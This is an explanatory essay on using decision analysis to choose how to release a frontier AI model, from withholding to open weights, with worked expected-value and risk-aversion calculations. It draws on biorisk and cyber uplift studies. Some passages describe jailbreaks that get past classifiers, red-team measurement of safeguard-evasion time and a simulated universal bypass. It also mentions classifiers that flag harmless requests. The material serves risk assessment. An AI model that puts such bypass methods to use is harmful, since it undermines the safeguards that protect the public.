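# Deciding Whether to Release an AI Model That Has a Small Chance of Catastrophic Misuse

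## The release decision and the terms used to analyse it

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whether to let anyone else use it and, if so, who may use it and how. Most uses of a capable general-purpose model are beneficial, such as writing software, analysing data and looking for new drugs. But the same abilities can help someone who wants to do harm, and with the strongest models the worry extends to attacks that kill many people or disable infrastructure. The chance that any one release leads to such a catastrophe is probably small, but nobody knows exactly how small, and the loss would be enormous. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to permit a release.

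Decision analysis is a family of methods for choices like this. It grew out of statistics and operations research in the 1960s, and people have since applied it to oil wells, surgery and flood defences. An analyst lists the options, assigns probabilities and values to the possible outcomes of each, and compares the options by a stated rule. Even if the numbers are poor, two people who disagree about a release can use them to find out what they disagree about, such as the size of the danger or how much danger a given benefit justifies.

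### Four forms of release

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the release decision is largely a decision about who gets a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models published with their code and training data. For most purposes four are enough. The developer can withhold the model. It can give trusted access, running the model on its own computers and letting only vetted people or organisations use it. It can open a public API (application programming interface), through which any customer's software can send requests to the hosted model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to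 download, which makes the model "open-weight".

A developer that withholds the model forgoes the benefit but keeps every later choice open. Some danger remains, because thieves may steal the weights or other developers may release something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of the release decision, Commey (2026) points out that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. It may therefore delay the people defending a small organisation's network but not a state agency, which may have several such routes.

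Trusted access lets the developer serve some of the people who would gain most from a dangerous ability. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests in risky areas and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a version in November that keeps the split, and organisations working on security or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted model.

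Deciding whom to trust with access is difficult. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that a developer has to vet applicants, and that if it selects them by field of expertise, it may miss useful work from people it hadn't considered. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

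With a public API, the developer no longer chooses its users one by one, but it still runs the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the host can therefore monitor use, limit how fast anyone sends requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. These controls have drawbacks. Anthropic tuned the Fable 5 classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and required all traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic also concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to "jailbreaks", tricks that get past its safeguards.

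That statement came out because the US government had just tested the last of the controls, withdrawal. On June 12, three days after the launch, it barred foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts, access returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases and also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thought the bypass far too minor to justify the order. Whoever was right about that, a hosted model used by a great many people went away and came back, altered, in under three weeks. (Withdrawal only stops future use, of course. It does not take back anything a user has already learned or built.)

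Developers cannot do this with open weights, because they have no control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. The holder can alter the copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a defining feature of the problem that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This view carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, co-wrote the framework.

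The same framework lists many benefits of open models. Users can adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect, researchers can study their inner workings, and smaller firms can build on them without depending on a few suppliers. The benefits and dangers often have the same cause. Because an open model can run on the user's own machine, a hospital can use it to process patient records without sending them to anyone, and an attacker can use it without being monitored.

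Developers have more release options than the four categories suggest. Kembery and Reed suggest making a separate judgement for each combination of access type (chat, API, an API for further training, downloadable weights) and user group (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public). A developer can also change the form of release over time. Tse and colleagues think it is often more useful to ask which channel to use than whether to release at all.

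### Why a small chance of a huge loss is hard to judge

The difference between a chance of one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters when the possible loss is large, even though most people would call both "very unlikely". It hardly matters when the stakes are low. If the possible loss is $500 billion, the average loss is $5 billion at one in a hundred and $0.5 billion at one in a thousand, so a release that brings in $2 billion would cover the average loss only in the second case.

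A record of safe releases does little to correct a wrong estimate of a small risk. Suppose a developer makes twenty releases, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The chance that all twenty pass without one is 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 98%. If the true figure is 1% per release, the chance of a clean record is still about 82%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should, after twenty safe releases, favour the lower one by only about 55 to 45, though most people would feel much more reassured than that.

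Small risks also add up across releases. If fifty releases each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each increase seems acceptable by itself.

Intuition can also make people too cautious. When a disaster is vivid enough, they tend to overlook how likely it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $500 billion is an average loss of $500, and few people would give up a useful technology to avoid that. The answer changes somewhere between a chance of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and intuition doesn't help find where.

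### The basic terms, on a small gamble

Suppose a firm has $100 million and can take a gamble with a 90% chance of leaving it with $121 million and a 10% chance of leaving it with nothing.

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.9 × $121 million + 0.1 × $0 = $108.9 million. This is more than the $100 million the firm already has, so a firm that cares only about expected value accepts the gamble. That policy is sensible for someone who faces many small gambles, since the wins and losses roughly even out, but a firm that takes this gamble once and loses has no later rounds in which to make the money back.

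A *utility function* is a scale for outcomes that takes such worries into account. Suppose the firm's utility is the square root of its money in millions of dollars. Its present $100 million has a utility of 10, the $121 million it would have after winning has a utility of 11, and having no money has a utility of 0. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9, which is less than 10, so the firm declines even though the gamble would make it richer on average. Winning would add 1 unit of utility and losing would remove 10, so the loss outweighs the win even though it is only a ninth as likely.

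A decision-maker who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value shows *risk aversion*. Their utility function flattens as the amounts grow, so each further million adds less utility than the one before. A decision-maker whose utility function is a straight line has no risk aversion and ranks every gamble by its expected value.

The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that the decision-maker considers as good as the gamble. For this firm it is $98.01 million, since the square root of 98.01 is 9.9. The firm would give up the gamble for any larger sure amount. The certainty equivalent is useful because it is in dollars, whereas a utility of 9.9 has no meaning outside the calculation.

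The gamble itself did not require the firm to use a square root, and with a somewhat straighter curve the firm would have accepted it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition that leaves open how to combine them. They also argue that deciding whether a general-purpose model's risk is acceptable may be the hardest step in safety engineering, because it takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that the company's engineers and managers should not make the moral judgement alone.

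A *decision tree* is a diagram of the whole problem. A square marks a choice, a circle marks a chance event, and each branch ends in an outcome with a value. The firm's tree begins with a square and two branches. "Decline" leads directly to an outcome worth 100. "Accept" leads to a circle with two branches, one with a 90% chance of 121 and the other with a 10% chance of 0. The tree adds nothing for a gamble this simple, but it is useful when choices and chance events alternate, as they do when a developer tests a model, sees the result and only then decides whether to release it.

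*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) gave an early definition for open models, as the added risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe this year is 0.5% if a developer withholds its model, because attackers have other tools, and 0.6% if it releases the model. The release is then responsible for 0.1 percentage points, and attributing the full 0.6% to it would make almost any release look reckless. *Uplift* is the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success that comes from using the model. It concerns one actor's attempt, while marginal risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a successful attempt does.

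### The worked example

The figures below are invented and do not describe any actual model. Uplift studies provide at most some of the inputs needed for a real estimate. Amounts are in billions of dollars over one year, for society as a whole.

| Form of release | Benefit | Added chance of catastrophe | Result without catastrophe | Result with catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
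| Trusted access | 2 | 0.01% | 2 | −998 |
| Public API | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | −990 |
| Open weights | 14 | 1% | 14 | −986 |

A catastrophe costs 1,000, or one trillion dollars, which represents about 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. US government agencies use roughly that figure to value preventing one death. The benefit arrives whether or not the catastrophe happens, so the last column is the benefit minus 1,000. On a decision tree, the release decision is a square with four branches. The "Withhold" branch ends immediately, and each of the other three leads to a circle with two outcomes.

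Withholding is scored as zero because the example measures everything against it, not because the world is safe if the model is withheld. The comparison therefore excludes any catastrophe that would have happened anyway, through a rival's model or without AI. The chances in the table are marginal, meaning that they are the changes in probability due to release.

The example also assumes a single size of catastrophe, though real ones would vary, and it covers only one year. Commey adds up benefits minus harms over an unlimited future, giving later years less weight, and then subtracts a separate one-time loss for harms that persist because nobody can recall the model. The example omits this loss, so it somewhat overstates the case for open weights.

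Even so, the table shows why these decisions are hard. Publishing the weights turns out best in 99 cases out of 100, and in those cases anyone judging by results would approve of the choice. But a decision-maker who went by expected value would choose the public API, and a risk-averse one might choose an even more cautious option.

The developer first lists the forms of release, including withholding the model, and estimates the benefit of each, the chance of catastrophe it adds and the size of the loss. The developer also chooses a rule for comparing the options, which may be expected value, a utility function or a fixed ceiling on risk, preferably before seeing the estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also places the setting of criteria in the first stage of risk management, before any analysis. The developer then draws a decision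 tree and calculates the value of each branch. Finally, the developer varies the uncertain numbers to see whether the choice changes, checks whether a test or a smaller release could resolve the uncertainty, and repeats the process when new evidence arrives.

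## Estimating the misuse harm each form of release adds

The worked example assumed that a public API adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year and that open weights add 1%. A real developer has to estimate these figures, usually starting from test scores that measure, for example, how well a model answers biology questions or breaks into a practice network. To get from a score to a probability, an analyst must estimate how many people will try to cause a catastrophe in a year, how likely each of them is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. The analyst makes these estimates both without and with the model, and the difference is the marginal risk.

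Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 0.05% chance of success without the model. The chance of a catastrophe that year is then about 0.5%. If a public API raises each attacker's chance to 0.06%, the total rises to 0.6%, which gives the 0.1 percentage points in the example. If open weights raise it to 0.15%, the total rises to 1.5%, an increase of one percentage point. But the total would also reach 1.5% if open weights raised each attacker's chance only to 0.075% and twice as many people tried. An uplift study, which compares volunteers who have a model with volunteers who don't, can detect a change in the chance of success but not in the number of people who try.

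### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the whole conversion for one narrow threat: a person acting alone, or nearly alone, who tries to start an epidemic. The calculation multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with the education and money to attempt it
2. the share of them who could do the laboratory work
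3. the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, including avoiding arrest
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a completed attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti considers three groups of people: about 150,000 specialists with doctorates in laboratory biology, about 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, and about 200 million others. Graduates outnumber specialists by more than a hundred to one, so a model that makes a few more graduates capable can matter more than one that makes specialists much more capable.

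The evidence for the six quantities is uneven. Governments count graduates, and records of natural epidemics go back to 1600. But hardly anyone has attempted such an attack, so estimates of the share of people who would try rely on opinion surveys, terrorism records and a good deal of judgement. Righetti rates the public evidence as low both for that share and for the chance that an attack would spread.

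The calculation gives a 0.15% chance per year of an epidemic from a lone attacker in the world as it was in 2025. Righetti then supposes that a randomised trial finds that a future model enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and that a panel of national-security judges rates the attack plans it helps to write as satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out the technical side would then rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1%. The risk would rise sevenfold while the number of able people rose elevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. At $8.75 million per life, a figure from the US emergency-management agency, the extra 12,000 deaths come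 to about $100 billion a year.

Those figures describe a hypothetical model with no safeguards. They are much larger than the ones in the worked example, where open weights add a 1% chance a year of 100,000 deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Expected deaths are the product of the six quantities, so raising two of them together can increase expected deaths far more than raising either alone. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who try rises, to one in a million, they stay below 33,000. If both rise, they pass 100,000. A model that made an attack easier might well also make it more tempting, and a laboratory trial would not measure that second effect.

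Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft of the report first and may have anchored on its numbers. Among the six experts alone, expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. That increase is a sixth of Righetti's, and the increase matters more for a release decision than the level. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

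### Why the average is larger than the middle estimate

Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from 100,000 runs, each of which draws every input at random from its plausible range. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, which can be several times the median when a few results are enormous. This seems to affect the baseline figure. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average comes to 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the 2,000 that Righetti reports.

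A rough calculation (not Righetti's) shows how far the mean exceeds the median. It assumes that expected deaths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithm follows a bell curve. The spread of that bell curve, σ, is ln(top/bottom) / 3.29, where top and bottom are the ends of the 90% range. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). For a range of 1,200 to 305,000, σ is about 1.68 and the multiplier is about 4.1, so a median of 14,000 deaths gives a mean of about 58,000. The baseline range of 146 to 35,000 gives a multiplier of 4.0 and a mean of about 8,000.

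On these assumptions, the hypothetical model adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, and the cost rises from $100 billion to around $440 billion, even though the threat is the same. A developer that used the median in an expected-value calculation would understate the harm by a factor of about four. Another advantage of means is that the difference between two means always equals the mean of the difference, which is not true of medians.

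The mean depends heavily on the worst cases, about which the least is known. Most of the sources Righetti consulted on the size of epidemics imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Anyone who gives a mean should therefore say what it assumes about the extreme cases. Using the median avoids disputes over those assumptions, but it leaves most of the harm out of the calculation.

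### Adding safeguards and the form of release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the harm that remains once a hosted model has safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to attack its safeguards. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need, and the developer records how long each red team member takes to get useful answers. A separate team tests how long a banned user takes to regain access, and the developer adds that time to the total.

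Time is a useful measure because attackers eventually give up. Suppose each of the ten attackers from the start of this section gives up after 20 weeks. Without any model, 20 weeks of work gives a 0.05% chance of success. With an unprotected model, it gives 0.15%. If the attacker has to spend 8 of those weeks getting past safeguards, the remaining 12 weeks of work give a 0.06% chance. Releasing the model with safeguards therefore adds 0.01 percentage points per attacker, or 0.1 points across all ten. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the added expected harm is $1 billion a year.

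The general version allows for the fact that some people persist longer than others:

U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here U is the expected harm the release adds, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, p_none(t) is their chance of success after time t without the model, and p_post(t) is their chance with the safeguarded model. To get p_post, the developer shifts the success curve for the unprotected model later by the time that evading the safeguards takes. The developer releases the model only if U is below a threshold T chosen beforehand.

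After release the red team keeps working, because a large public will find tricks that a small team missed. If estimated harm is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a trick that made the model answer any request. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed T, because attackers still had months of work to do. A one-month response would be too slow if an attack took only a few days.

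They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. Righetti's results give a reason to worry about the assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed, because growth in ability and growth in interest compound. The method also covers only hosted models, since with open weights the evasion time is close to zero and the developer cannot make repairs.

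Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simpler formula for every form of release. For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the results for all types, and multiply the total by a number that depends on the form of release, which is 1 for a public API.

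They apply this to cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. The table gives their results for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
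| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for trusted access varies with the attacker. It is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely get through vetting, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, vetting and monitoring would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-API level (1 divided by 67.9). Cybercrime might cost anywhere from $100 billion a year, which would put the limit at about 7%, to $1 trillion, which would put it at about 0.7%.

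Anterola and colleagues warn against using these numbers for an actual release. They guessed the multipliers without any measurements, and chose the figures for each type of attack to make the baseline total $500 billion. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas their total covers a year of attacks, most of them small. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, payment fraud and other common crime. Their figures also depend less on the model's most worrying ability than one might expect. Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a company network in six of ten tries, but the estimate for a model that failed every time would still be $49.9 billion.

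Most of the $67.9 billion is therefore a steady cost, which the worked example would subtract from the benefits whether or not a catastrophe happens. Taken at face value, it would exceed the public API's $10 billion benefit several times over. The relative risk of open weights also matters. In the worked example they are ten times as risky as a public API, but Anterola and colleagues treat them as only twice as risky. With their ratio, open weights would add a 0.2% chance of catastrophe instead of 1%, and publishing the weights would give the best average result of the four options. Nobody has yet measured which ratio is more accurate.

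They give no figure for biological attacks. Analysts can use police reports and insurance claims to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check an estimate against.

### What trials and forecasters have found

The best direct evidence on biological uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together stand in for a procedure with dangerous uses. It randomly assigned some to use the leading models of summer 2025, with their safety classifiers off, while the rest had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%),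 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

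The trial bears on Righetti's scenario, in which ten more graduates in every hundred succeed. A rough calculation from the published counts (again not the researchers' own) puts AI's effect on the completion rate between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. If that is right, the models of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's threshold, at least for these volunteers on these tasks. The comparison is loose because the trial was shorter than the one Righetti imagined, the volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and they practised the steps separately instead of running a whole project. Righetti is one of the trial's co-authors.

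Tests on a computer give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that relied on such tests alone would probably overestimate what the same people could do in a laboratory. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and what someone would need to know to estimate real-world risk.

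A developer releasing a model now also cannot simply reuse the 2025 laboratory result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. That wrong advice was therefore part of what held the novices back, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

Newer trials have mostly tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that non-experts had made with and without a model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but it made a material difference to the plans in only one of the four areas.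 Expert-quality answers therefore don't establish uplift, since the user might find the same information elsewhere or be unable to use it.

Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group on written protocols. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next version slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no error ranges, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

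Marginal risk also depends on the comparison a developer chooses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with an existing model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds. But the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help a great deal.

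Trials can't measure how many people will try to cause harm or what happens outside the laboratory, so analysts also ask forecasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, describes it as the largest study of expert views on the subject. Righetti's similar estimate, a rise from 0.15% to about 1%, is not independent evidence because it used this survey as an input.

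Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks in the Hong trial, but far fewer did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak would become about twice as likely. The smaller increase in outbreak risk makes sense because an attacker needs more than success in the laboratory.

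Peppin and colleagues (2024) made the sceptical case earlier, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the existing research, judged much of it speculative or weak in method, and found little sign of immediate danger from the models then available. They called for a clear account of how a model would lead to harm, and sound tests of that account. Later work has partly provided both. The trial results support their caution about inferring danger directly from a test score. The results give much less support for confidence that the models of late 2026 are safe, because those models are considerably more capable than the ones used in the trial.

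Based on this evidence, a developer could reasonably use an uplift range that starts near zero and extends well above 2.6 for a newer model. It could use a separate range for how many people will attempt misuse, and include the extreme cases when calculating the mean. The estimate will still span at least a factor of ten.

### Estimating the benefits

A developer that counts only the harm a release adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If users would otherwise have had a model nearly as good, most of what they do with the new one doesn't count as added benefit.

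Revenue is the easiest benefit to measure, but it leaves out any value customers get from the model beyond the price they pay. For open weights, which are often free to download, revenue may be close to zero. A better approach is to survey users on how much they would want to be paid to go back to the next-best model for a year. If 50 million people would each want $150, the gain is $7.5 billion. The following invented breakdown, in billions of dollars, would produce the benefits in the worked example.

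| Form of release | Users' gains | Defence | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Public API | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Open weights | 9.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 14 |

Defence here means using the model to find and repair weaknesses, detect attacks or respond to them. In this breakdown, trusted access provides only a seventh of the total benefit of open weights, but half of the defensive benefit, because vetting can admit the defenders who protect the most people. Trusted access would still leave out many smaller organisations.

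An analyst has to count defence only once, either as a benefit or as a reduction in the attackers' chance of success. Counting it as both makes the release look too good. Anterola and colleagues leave defence out of their main estimate. If they assume it prevents half of the added harm from common cybercrime, their public-API figure falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Even if it prevented all of that harm, more skilled attacks would still add about $18 billion.

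Research is the hardest benefit to estimate. Most projects that use a new model will produce little, and a few may produce something very valuable, so the mean benefit is larger than the median, as it is for harm from epidemics. At $10 million per life, a medical advance that prevents 100 deaths a year is worth $1 billion a year. Using the mean for epidemics but the median for medical discoveries biases the comparison against release.

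It is harder still to decide how much the estimate should include. In *When Is It Important That Open-Weight Models Aren't Released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that open weights with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities might cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Greenblatt argued that publishing them might still do more good than harm, mainly because open models might reduce larger dangers from AI, above all that people lose control of it. They might do this partly by letting more outsiders do safety research.

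At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $1 trillion. The worked example's $14 billion benefit would have to be about 70 times larger to offset that, and no likely increase in the estimated gains to users or ordinary research would be enough. The argument works only if the analyst counts a reduction in some far bigger risk. If that risk is the death of all 8 billion people alive, lowering its yearly chance by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives a year in expectation and balance the loss.

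No study could detect a change of one in 80,000, and someone who thinks open weights make loss of control more likely would count the same item as a harm. This doesn't justify setting the item to zero, because zero is also a guess. But the item can outweigh everything anyone has measured, so an analyst who includes it should list it separately and show which form of release comes out best with and without it.

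## Calculating expected value and certainty equivalents on a decision tree

A developer can calculate what each form of release is worth from its estimates of the benefit, the added chance of catastrophe and the size of the loss. In the worked example, with all amounts in billions of dollars, a release brings a benefit B whether or not there is a catastrophe, and with probability p it also causes a loss L of 1,000. Its expected value is therefore B − pL.

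| Form of release | Benefit B | Probability p | Expected loss pL | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 2 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Public API | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 |
| Open weights | 14 | 1% | 10 | 4 |

The public API has the highest expected value. Moving from trusted access to the API adds 8 to the benefit and 0.9 to the expected loss, while moving from the API to open weights adds 4 to the benefit and 9 to the expected loss. Publishing the weights is still better than withholding the model, but its expected value is 5 lower than the API's.

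Expected value depends only on the product of probability and loss, so a 10% chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $1 billion. Most people would find the second more worrying, and a utility function can express that worry.

### The certainty equivalent of a release

Decision analysts often use the exponential utility function, u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R), where x is the outcome in dollars and R is the risk tolerance, also in dollars. A smaller R means more risk aversion. SAS's *The DTREE Procedure*, the manual for a commercial decision-tree program, notes that an exponential function fits many people's utility curves quite well within a reasonable range of amounts. Choosing R is a separate problem, so the calculations here try three values.

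A release ends with B, or with B − L if there is a catastrophe. Its certainty equivalent (CE) takes three steps to find.

1. Average the utilities of the two outcomes. This gives 1 − [(1 − p) e^(−B/R) + p e^(−(B − L)/R)].
2. Take out the factor that both terms share, which leaves 1 − e^(−B/R) [1 − p + p e^(L/R)].
3. Find the sure amount with the same utility, by setting this equal to 1 − e^(−CE/R) and solving for CE.

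The result is

CE = B − R ln(1 − p + p e^(L/R))

For the public API at R = 500, L/R is 2 and e² is about 7.389. The bracket is 0.999 + 0.001 × 7.389 = 1.006389, its natural logarithm is 0.00637, and 500 times that is 3.18. The certainty equivalent is 10 − 3.18 = 6.82.

| Form of release | Expected value | CE at R = 500 | CE at R = 250 | CE at R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
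| Trusted access | 1.9 | 1.68 | 0.66 | −0.93 |
| Public API | 9 | 6.82 | −3.05 | −17.5 |
| Open weights | 4 | −16.97 | −93.3 | −167.2 |

The best choice is the public API at R = 500, trusted access at R = 250 and withholding at R = 200. The estimates of benefit and danger are the same in every column, so only the attitude to risk changes the best choice.

The preferred option is the API when R is above about 287, trusted access when R is between about 221 and 287, and withholding when R is lower. People whose risk tolerances are 350 and 900 would therefore both choose the API and have no need to settle their difference. Between 200 and 300, a fairly small change in R can alter the decision.

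Open weights do badly under even mild risk aversion. Their certainty equivalent turns negative when R falls to about 1,545, while the API's is still about 8.6. But if open weights were only twice as dangerous as the API, the ratio Anterola and colleagues guessed for cyberattacks, their certainty equivalent at R = 500 would be 7.65, higher than the API's 6.82. At R = 250 it would be −11.5, and trusted access would again be the best choice.

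The large negative numbers arise because exponential utility counts each dollar of expected loss more heavily when the possible loss is large compared with R. The API's expected loss is always 1, but it reduces the certainty equivalent by 3.18 at R = 500, by 13.05 at R = 250 and by 27.5 at R = 200. A 10% chance of losing 10 has the same expected loss but would reduce the certainty equivalent by only 1.01 at R = 500.

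### Break-even probabilities

The chance of catastrophe is usually the least certain number in the calculation. A developer can avoid relying on a single estimate of it by calculating the *break-even probability*, the chance at which releasing and withholding are equally good.

Withholding is worth zero, so the break-even probability is the p that makes the certainty equivalent zero. Setting R ln(1 − p + p e^(L/R)) equal to B, dividing by R and removing the logarithm gives 1 + p(e^(L/R) − 1) = e^(B/R). Therefore

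p* = (e^(B/R) − 1) / (e^(L/R) − 1)

For a decision-maker with no risk aversion the formula reduces to B/L.

| Form of release | Estimated chance | Risk-neutral | R = 500 | R = 250 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.063% | 0.015% | 0.0068% |
| Public API | 0.1% | 1% | 0.32% | 0.076% | 0.035% |
| Open weights | 1% | 1.4% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.049% |

Releasing is better than withholding when the estimated chance of catastrophe is below the break-even figure. For a risk-neutral developer, the true chance for the API could be almost ten times the estimate and releasing would still be better. For a developer with R = 500, it could be about three times the estimate. Since an estimate of misuse harm may span a factor of ten or more, only the risk-neutral developer can be fairly comfortable releasing the API.

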